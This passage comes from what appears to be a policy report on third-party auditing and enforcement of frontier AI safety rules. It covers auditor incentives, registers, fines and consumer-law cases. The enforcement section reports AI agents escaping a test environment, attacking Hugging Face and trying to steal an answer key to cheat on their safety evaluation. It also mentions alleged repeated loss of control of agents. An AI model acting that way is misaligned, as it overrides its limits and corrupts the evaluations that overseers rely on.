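- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for each and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior staff responsible;
- a list of the people involved in the audit;
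- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the method and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act doesn't define "substantially complied", so auditors could reach different conclusions about Company X. The company kept its promise for seven of nine models, or 78%. If the auditor tested 60 claims and found only this one false, the company could also say that 98% of its claims were true. Another auditor might ignore both percentages and fail the company because Model J was its most capable model. The Act also leaves open whether a company can remedy a breach by testing a model late, and whether one serious breach can outweigh dozens of minor duties that the company met. The penalty clause, by contrast, applies to any failure to comply with the framework, substantial or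 not.

An auditor can limit the damage by giving a separate verdict on each duty, along with the counts that support it. Homewood and colleagues mention a scale of compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant, which would suit Company X better than a single pass or fail. The report should also explain what the auditor treated as material and describe the method in enough detail for readers to place the audit on the scale of assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

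DLA Piper points out that the Act doesn't define "internal controls" either. Latham & Watkins suggest they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight, procedures for escalating incidents and regular internal reviews. For Company X, the most revealing control is the access system, which let staff use an untested model. If the company doesn't fix it, the same failure could easily happen again next year.

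Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a slow audit could delay publication for months.

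The company chooses the redactions, though it must describe and justify them. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly gives the state a right to the full text. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, which suggests legislators expected officials to obtain some of them. The Act also does not specify who writes the summary. Homewood and colleagues note that in finance the reviewer often writes it to reduce bias, and Illinois could recommend the same.

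Companies will have strong reasons to argue over the wording of audit reports. The law firm Cooley warns that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings could serve as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. An auditor could discourage pressure by stating in the report which findings the company asked it to change.

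### Trying the procedure on real systems

Technology trade groups opposed the Illinois audit requirement, arguing that there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls this argument weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the law requires only a fairly modest check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies hold a trial audit before the requirement takes effect, which would also show how far the trade groups were right.

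There is a little evidence from smaller systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a procedure for outsiders to examine an AI system and tried it on two. The assessor identifies everyone with a role in the system, from leaders to the people it affects, and interviews them about each stage of its life. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then rates both the process and its outcomes at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The system as a whole receives one of four grades:

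1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

Illinois auditors could usefully adopt the first grade. Without it, an auditor who can't see enough to judge a company would have to either pass or accuse it without evidence.

One of the two trials concerned a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm. Interviews with four employees revealed that leaders had pushed for the tool largely to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team had not consulted the tool's intended users enough, and a designer admitted to "building something that no one was asking for". The firm had abandoned the tool before the trial.

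The other tool helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people there. One of them used the tool and wanted to know how it affected people, but had no way to find out. Staff without a technical background found some questions hard to answer. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and some interviewees struggled to remember early decisions. Models and teams change quickly at a frontier developer, so this is a good reason for a yearly audit to collect records throughout the year instead of relying on people's memories at the end.

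The trials show that outsiders can uncover problems by asking the right people. But Kim and colleagues collected no data, model results or documents, so they couldn't check what interviewees told them against records, which is the most important step for catching false claims. They also asked six experts about the procedure. Most found it clear and comprehensive, but one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, the kind that frontier developers make. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment, which supports making audits compulsory. The accounting firm PwC, which could profit from a market for such assessments, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

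### When a weak framework passes

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Illinois requires only a compliance review, which a company can pass without fault and still be unsafe.

Suppose Company Y promises that outsiders will test every model before release, and does this for 19 models out of 20, while Company Z promises only that it "may arrange outside testing where appropriate" and arranges none. An auditor would have to report a deviation at Company Y but could find nothing wrong at Company Z. Anyone who compared only the audit verdicts would trust the wrong company, and Company Y's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less next year.

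The Act limits this only slightly. A framework must describe the company's approach to all ten topics, so it can't leave out internal use or the security of model weights, but the company decides what each approach is. Even the company whose framework Stelling and colleagues scored lowest could pass an audit by doing the little it had promised.

Audits can reasonably start with compliance, because experts still disagree about which safety tests are right, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out. An auditor who judged whether a framework is adequate today would largely be substituting one opinion for another. The centre wants other states to go further and set standards for what an adequate framework contains.

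Until a state does so, auditors can make weak frameworks easier to see. If Company Z's auditor listed 40 of the company's 60 commitments as too vague to test, few readers would take the clean verdict as an endorsement of the framework. The Illinois agency must report to the legislature each year from January 2029 and may recommend changes to the Act. It could use these lists to propose which commitments the law should require in firmer terms.

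## Choosing, paying and supervising auditors

In Illinois, a frontier developer will hire its own auditor, and the auditor will usually have a reason to be lenient because it hopes to be hired again the next year. It could treat a serious breach as minor, accept a weak explanation or stop investigating a little early, and outsiders would rarely be able to tell.

The conflict of interest does damage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that three firms could audit the fictional Company X, and that each has an independent 30% chance of sincerely considering the lack of testing on its Model J minor. If the state picks the firm, the company has a 30% chance of a mild report. If the company can talk to all three and hire the most lenient, the chance rises to about 66%, because there is only a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three consider the matter serious.

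Some advocates of audits expect auditors to protect their reputations. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them.

### Few auditors and few clients

Trade groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce have described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". They complained that the field lacks audit procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on standards for auditors. These groups oppose audit mandates, so they have a reason to exaggerate. But *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace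 Institute, a British research body, also found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

A full audit needs a team that can read training logs, judge a biology test and question executives. Many people with the technical skills already work for AI developers, which can pay far more than a nonprofit evaluator. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company has much the same reason to please it as one who hopes for another contract. A waiting period before auditors may join a company they have examined would help with this problem, which rules about fees don't address.

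The shortage of clients matters as much as the shortage of auditors. If four firms shared ten frontier developers, each would have two or three clients, and losing one would cost a firm between a third and a half of its income from these audits. The shortage of auditors can also protect a strict one, because a company can't easily replace its auditor when the other firms are busy, but only if the law requires the company to have an audit.

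A company can withhold access as well as payment. METR received no payment for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, but it depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could edit its text. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes evaluators as subordinates who "depend on access to their APIs", the interfaces through which outsiders use a company's models. An evaluator who publishes a harsh finding may wait longer for access to the next model, or never get it. A legal right of access, which Illinois gives its auditors, removes much of this pressure.

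### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

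They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. A random draw, not the plant, decided which auditor went where.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever they found.
3. Independent technical staff went back to some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

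The other plants went on hiring auditors as before, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Many of the same audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

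The plants also reduced their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, a modest amount. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most.

The economists tested the three changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each would achieve alone. An invented example suggests why they work well together. Suppose an audit firm has four clients, each worth $1 million a year. If it reports a serious breach at one of them, it has a 50% chance of losing that client, an average loss of $500,000. If it hides the breach, there is a 20% chance that someone repeats the audit and, if so, a 50% chance that they notice the breach. The firm would then lose all four clients. That is a 10% chance of losing $4 million, or $400,000 on average, so the firm expects to lose less by hiding the breach. If auditors are assigned at random, an honest report costs the firm nothing,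 and the same weak check is enough to deter it from lying.

### What carries over to AI companies

Paying auditors from a pool is the easiest part to copy. Suppose eight frontier developers have combined revenues of $80 billion, and each needs a $2 million audit. A levy of 0.02% of revenue would cover the $16 million total. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $4 million, and one with $600 million would pay $120,000. The levy would therefore also deal with the complaint that audits cost small developers too much.

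Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar arrangement, an AI Assessment Fund paid for by the frontier companies, because charitable grants are unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. This would make each auditor less dependent on a single client, but the companies as a group could still cut the fund's money after a run of bad reports. A levy set by law would be safer. Anthropic itself suggested government or pooled funding in its June 2026 policy framework.

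Random assignment is much harder with so few auditors. If three firms are qualified to audit a company, but one helped write the company's safety tests and another has just hired two of its former managers, only one firm without a conflict of interest is left to draw. A new auditor also needs months to learn the company's systems, and every change of auditor exposes the company's secrets to more people. A regulator could reasonably assign an auditor for three years and then replace it, which would give up some of the randomness but still prevent the company from choosing its own auditor.

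Repeat checks would work well for facts but badly for judgements. Two honest measurements of a chimney's dust should roughly agree, because it gives off a definite amount. Similarly, a second team could rerun the tests on a saved copy of a model, or compare the access logs with the approval dates again, provided the company has preserved them. But a third reviewer would only have added another opinion when METR and Anthropic disagreed in November 2026 about whether models had crossed an early warning threshold.

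Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, so a bad reading mattered to the plant's owner. An honest audit of an AI company may have much less effect on the company's behaviour if it leads to no penalty. Researchers won't be able to repeat the experiment on frontier developers, because a trial with ten companies could detect only an enormous effect. Officials will have to rely on the comparison with Gujarat, which is a good guide to auditors' incentives but not to the practical details.

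### Letting the company hire, with conditions

The mildest reform lets the company hire its auditor but forbids the auditor from owning shares in the company, selling it other services or earning a bonus for a favourable report. US law already bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and it makes independent board members, rather than managers, responsible for hiring them.

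Anthropic's June framework would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers would also have to be free of major conflicts of interest. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and would publish a review covering the quality of the report's analysis, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement with the main claims. The evaluator could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review, as long as it protected confidential information.

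That freedom to publish is the most valuable part, because a company that can't edit the review has fewer ways to soften it. But under this arrangement the fee gives every paid auditor a financial interest, and banning bonuses for good results doesn't stop auditors from hoping to have their contracts renewed. If a law keeps this model, it should at least make contracts last several years and require a company that dismisses its auditor early to explain why to the regulator.

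### Registers and licences

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Transparency Coalition, whose experts testified on the bills, says only registered auditors may offer or carry out AI audits.

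The Assembly committee's analysis covers SB 813 as it stood in July. That version would have set up a commission to write two kinds of standard. Minimum standards would cover whether a system meets California law, while advanced ones would cover whether it goes substantially beyond the law and follows the best current practice. The commission would also have written procedures for suspending or removing an auditor, taking account of:

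- failure to follow the standards;
- material misrepresentations in an audit report;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate records;
- conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. The objection was reasonable, and the final law seems to reflect it. Transparency Coalition writes that SB 813 now calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups of interested parties.

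A register lets the state remove a bad auditor, but someone has to discover the bad audit first. In US finance, PCAOB inspectors re-examine a selection of each audit firm's files, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the others. The July version of SB 813 did not require anyone to re-examine finished audits. Without that requirement, a lenient auditor runs little risk until one of its clients has a public disaster, as was also true under the old arrangement in Gujarat.

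The Californian register also doesn't guarantee auditors any customers yet, because neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the register must be fully operating by 1 January 2029. Illinois's audit duty begins a year earlier, so the first legally required audits of this kind may take place before California has finished deciding which auditors are qualified.

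Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to study licensing for AI auditors and recommend a law. Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if the commission's work goes to plan.

### An industry standards body

Developers could instead fund a body that writes standards for audits and disciplines those who break them. US stockbrokers fund a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and fines those who break the rules. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

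An equivalent for AI could draw on the companies' own experts and change its rules faster than a legislature can. Shared standards have attracted some political interest. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called on countries and on companies such as Anthropic and Google to create standards committees.

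An AI industry body would lack two of FINRA's safeguards against control by its members. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single broker can control it, while an AI body would have about ten and would get most of its money from three or four of them. FINRA also answers to the SEC, which can reject its rules. No federal agency has that power over AI standards, and without one the companies would be supervising their own auditors. An industry body could usefully write technical standards, such as how to record the number of attempts in a test, but it shouldn't choose or discipline auditors unless a public body can overrule it.

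### Government evaluators

Evaluators employed by a government have no commercial conflict of interest. The European think tank interface wants EU countries to consider creating or expanding government evaluation bodies, citing France's national institute for AI security and its British and American counterparts. It also wants public grants and competitions to build up private assessors, so the two approaches can be combined.

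Government evaluators still need developers to give them access. Three of the four developers that promised it at the Bletchley summit were reportedly slow to give it to the UK's institute. Governments also struggle to match the industry's pay, and they have conflicts of interest too. For example, StateScoop reports that Californian agencies can now use Anthropic's Claude tools. A state that relies on a company's products may not welcome a finding that they are unsafe, although it has less at stake than an audit firm with only three clients.

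### Auditors inside the company

California may soon try a stricter arrangement. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1 to strengthen SB 53. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), state-assigned evaluators would work inside each large frontier developer. Large developers are those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this threshold would cover a company with no sales.

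More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, Johnson reports, and Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend whether California should require embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill follows the recommendations of the administration's report, that the state's attorney general is formally co-sponsoring it, and that several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed it. He strongly supports the bill, though he expects its technical problems to need fixing. The bill has not become law, and in 2025 legislators dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits from SB 53 before passing it.

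An embedded evaluator can watch people make decisions instead of reconstructing those decisions a year later from logs and memories. The METR team at Anthropic already has "employee-like access", but Anthropic invited the team and could presumably ask it to leave. Under AB 1, the state would choose the evaluators, which copies the most important feature of the Gujarat experiment.

Evaluators who share an office with company staff for years may start to see things the company's way. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits how long each one may stay at a site. California could set similar limits for evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their work.

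| Arrangement | Example | Who picks the auditor | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company-hired, with some ties banned | Illinois, from 2028 | The company | The auditor hopes for renewal |
| Public register | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company | Someone has to discover a bad audit first |
| Industry body | FINRA, for US stockbrokers | Depends on the body's rules | A few large members could dominate |
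| Government evaluators | The UK's AI Security Institute | The government | Low pay, and weak access without legal powers |
| Embedded evaluators | California's AB 1, if it passes | The state | Evaluators may grow close to the staff |

### The federal position

Congress could replace much of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license audit organisations, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, review their results, and suspend or revoke the licences of bad auditors. It could also refer audit findings to the US attorney general.

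Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give it unredacted documents, records and access to staff. The auditor would check whether the developer complies with the Act and whether its safety framework is adequate. The Illinois law doesn't require the second check. The developer would still choose its auditor from the licensed firms, but the auditor would know that a federal office would read its work.

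The draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and so could conflict with some of California's new proposals. Nobody has formally introduced it. Bills already before the House, such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

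Anthropic's position on licensing evaluators is unclear. In its June framework, the company suggested exploring a licensing system. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would not require evaluators to have a licence. Requiring licences could keep new evaluators away while there are so few, but without that requirement a company could hire almost anyone.

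The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes an accord from September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

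- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the accord.

The terms "internal controls", "external auditors" and "board committees" come from company accounting, and Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, once chaired the SEC. The accord lacks most of what makes those arrangements work in finance. Each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines don't include the names of any auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying the auditor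 will "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from a full compliance audit to a few tests of a public model.

Still, this is the first time Meta has agreed to an outside auditor under any of the schemes described so far, and officials would learn a good deal about the supply of auditors from six contracts signed within a month. If several companies hire the same firm, or hire accountants with no record in AI, the shortage is as bad as the trade groups claim. The task force could improve the accord with little effort by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, fee, contract length and scope of work, and to say who may dismiss the auditor.

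### Objections from both sides

Industry groups say audit mandates have come too early. In their letter on AB 1405, they argued that auditors should first have certification, professional standards, a duty of confidentiality and legal liability for misconduct. These demands are sensible, and California's two laws partly meet them. But few people will train for a profession without clients, and a legal duty to have an audit creates those clients. Illinois dealt with this by passing an audit requirement in 2026 that takes effect in 2028.

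TechNet also warned that companies could face conflicting definitions of best practice, since Ohio and Connecticut are considering their own audit schemes. This objection is stronger against advanced safety standards than against compliance audits, because two states can easily disagree about what counts as excellent. Auditors in both states would still draw the same conclusion from a log showing that staff used a model before its tests ended. The July version of SB 813 would have let companies reuse an audit from a similar scheme if it met California's requirements, and other states could copy that provision.

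Critics on the safety side have nearly the opposite worry, that evaluation suits the companies too well. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that people take up evaluation partly because it seems cooperative, and that it seems so only until the results call for something developers won't like. State assignment of auditors and a legal right of access answer part of this objection, but in all of these schemes auditors can only report, and someone else has to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

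Even independent auditors can also reach wrong conclusions if their tests are poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But to be effective, they need tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, a way to anticipate how people will use or misuse a system, and more agreement about which risks matter most. The Center regards all three as unsolved.

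Few specialists can judge a biology test or a model's behaviour, which is a reason to divide the audit work. Ordinary accountants can already check whether an approval came before a release, whether the list of models is complete and whether outside testers got the access the company had promised. Accounting firms have plenty of people who do this kind of checking for other industries. The specialists could then spend their time on the technical questions, under a regulator that assigns both groups and pays them from the same levy.

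## Responding to false, late or missing reports

An auditor can show that a company's report is false, but someone else has to make the company correct it or penalize the company. As of December 2026, authorities can enforce two sets of rules written for frontier developers, California's and the EU's. New York's law and the first parts of the Illinois law take effect in January 2027. The most serious case so far, California's suit against OpenAI, relies on older laws against deceiving and endangering the public.

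### How a bad report comes to light

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) said the aim was to steal an answer key so that the agent could cheat on its own safety evaluation. A score obtained that way would be false, but a company that hadn't noticed the theft could publish it in good faith.

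According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Regulators found out even later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complaining that the EU learned of it from a company's blog post.

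An incident can reveal much that no law required the company to report. Latham & Watkins summarise the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident, which closely follows California's. The event must involve either a death, an injury or a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company may have had no duty to report many of those episodes.

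Bad reports can also be discovered without an incident. A monitor such as the Midas Project can compare a company's framework with its model reports, an auditor can find a model missing from a list, and an employee can report a problem. The EU's AI Office has opened three channels for such tips, according to 高. Anyone can use the first to complain about a suspected breach. The second is for businesses that build on another company's model and find its documentation inadequate, and the third is for whistleblowers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can order companies to supply information for a market study. It can then open an investigation based on what it learns, according to Claims Journal (2025).

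### What the authorities can do

The OECD's only sanction is to remove a company from its HAIP Brand page. The OECD lists four grounds:

- the company was not based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not reported for over a year;
- it missed the deadline for answering a follow-up request;
- it acted out of line with its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

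None of these covers a vague answer. Removal also puts a company in the same position as Meta and xAI, which never joined, so it can matter only to companies that value being listed.

The EU has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Act allows fines for breaking the underlying rules and for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

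The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so this account reflects the companies' perspective.

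In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents in which their models had hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The case may depend on the AI Act's research exemption. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this, because both companies' models were being tested at the time.

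The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

In the United States, state attorneys general enforce the frontier AI laws. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. If the attorney general's office is too busy or unwilling to bring a case, a false report may have no consequences under the Act.

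### How much a fine would hurt

The state laws place their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. The table compares the maximum fines with company revenues of $500 million and $20 billion.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD listing | Removal from the brand page | None | None |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
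| New York and Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 17 hours of sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, and about 26 minutes for one with $20 billion. California would have to prove 600 violations by the larger company to match the EU's maximum fine of $600 million. If finishing a safety test would delay a release by a week and cost $20 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter a company from skipping the test, even if it were certain to be caught.

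The total fine depends on how a court counts violations. Three model reports that lack the same required section could count as one violation or three. New York's legislature originally passed fines ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

Companies below the revenue threshold face even less pressure. SB 53 forbids every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but ZwillGen describes its fines as applying only to large developers. On that reading, a well-funded start-up with little revenue would not be fined under SB 53 for lying about its model's catastrophic risks, even though it would be breaking the law.

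OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but called for a stronger version in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect the company's lead by hindering competitors.

### How consumer law reaches voluntary promises

If a company publicly promises to test its models in a secure environment, laws against deceptive business practices may apply to that promise, even though no law obliges the company to make it. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The agency has applied this test for decades to privacy policies, which companies often wrote voluntarily.

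The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order against the company, and can then seek fines if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A company's first false safety report might therefore cost it little, but if the report led to an order, later false reports could lead to fines.

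State law can be quicker. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each deceptive communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one, for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A false statement repeated in thousands of advertisements could cost a company far more than a single false statement in a report under SB 53.

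California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, although it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

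A court may have to decide what a company promises when it uses a word like "oversight". Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A company could claim constant oversight when no person was watching, though customers might well take the phrase to mean that someone was.

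Consumer law is poorly suited to some safety reports. Few people choose a chatbot after reading about the security of its model weights, so a company could argue that a false statement about it did not affect any consumer's decision. The case against the company would be stronger if business customers had asked about security before signing a contract. Very general claims, such as "safety is our priority", are also hard to prove false.

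### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. In October, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over potential consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Most other details come from an unnamed source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC sent the demands, each more than 50 pages long, on 14 October. It requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to question executives and send demands to outside AI organisations.

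The FTC's request for marketing materials matters because investigators could compare what each company told customers with its internal records of incidents. An agency with the power to compel evidence would then be testing the companies' self-reports. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC".

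A subpoena is a way of gathering evidence, so it doesn't show that either company broke the law. The investigation may take years. The FTC began examining in 2023 whether ChatGPT violated consumer-protection law, and Claims Journal described that inquiry as continuing in September 2025.

### Two disputes over wording and timing

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework required safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The model had reached the high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

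OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had said that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability.

Both readings may have been made in good faith, but OpenAI wrote the rule and then clarified it in the same document that announced the model. If companies can wait until a promise applies to decide what it means, an official will struggle to prove any breach. A regulator could require companies to publish clarifications as changes to the framework and apply them only to later models. The framework should also state whether a safeguard is required when any one condition is met or only when all are,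 because a misplaced "and" can decide whether the safeguard is compulsory.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google had promised in the 2023 White House commitments to publish a report for every significant new public release. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul summit commitments as well.

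Google said that the March version was an "experimental" release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It later maintained that it had honoured its Seoul commitments. Critics pointed out that the public was already using the model. Neither set of commitments specified how many days a company had to publish, and Google could dispute whether an experimental version counted as a release.

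SB 53 removes most of this ambiguity by requiring the transparency report before or at the time of deployment. But its definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, and a company could try to claim that exception for a public release it calls an "experiment". A regulator could rule this out by stating that a model counts as deployed once any member of the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release.

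### Protecting employees who speak up

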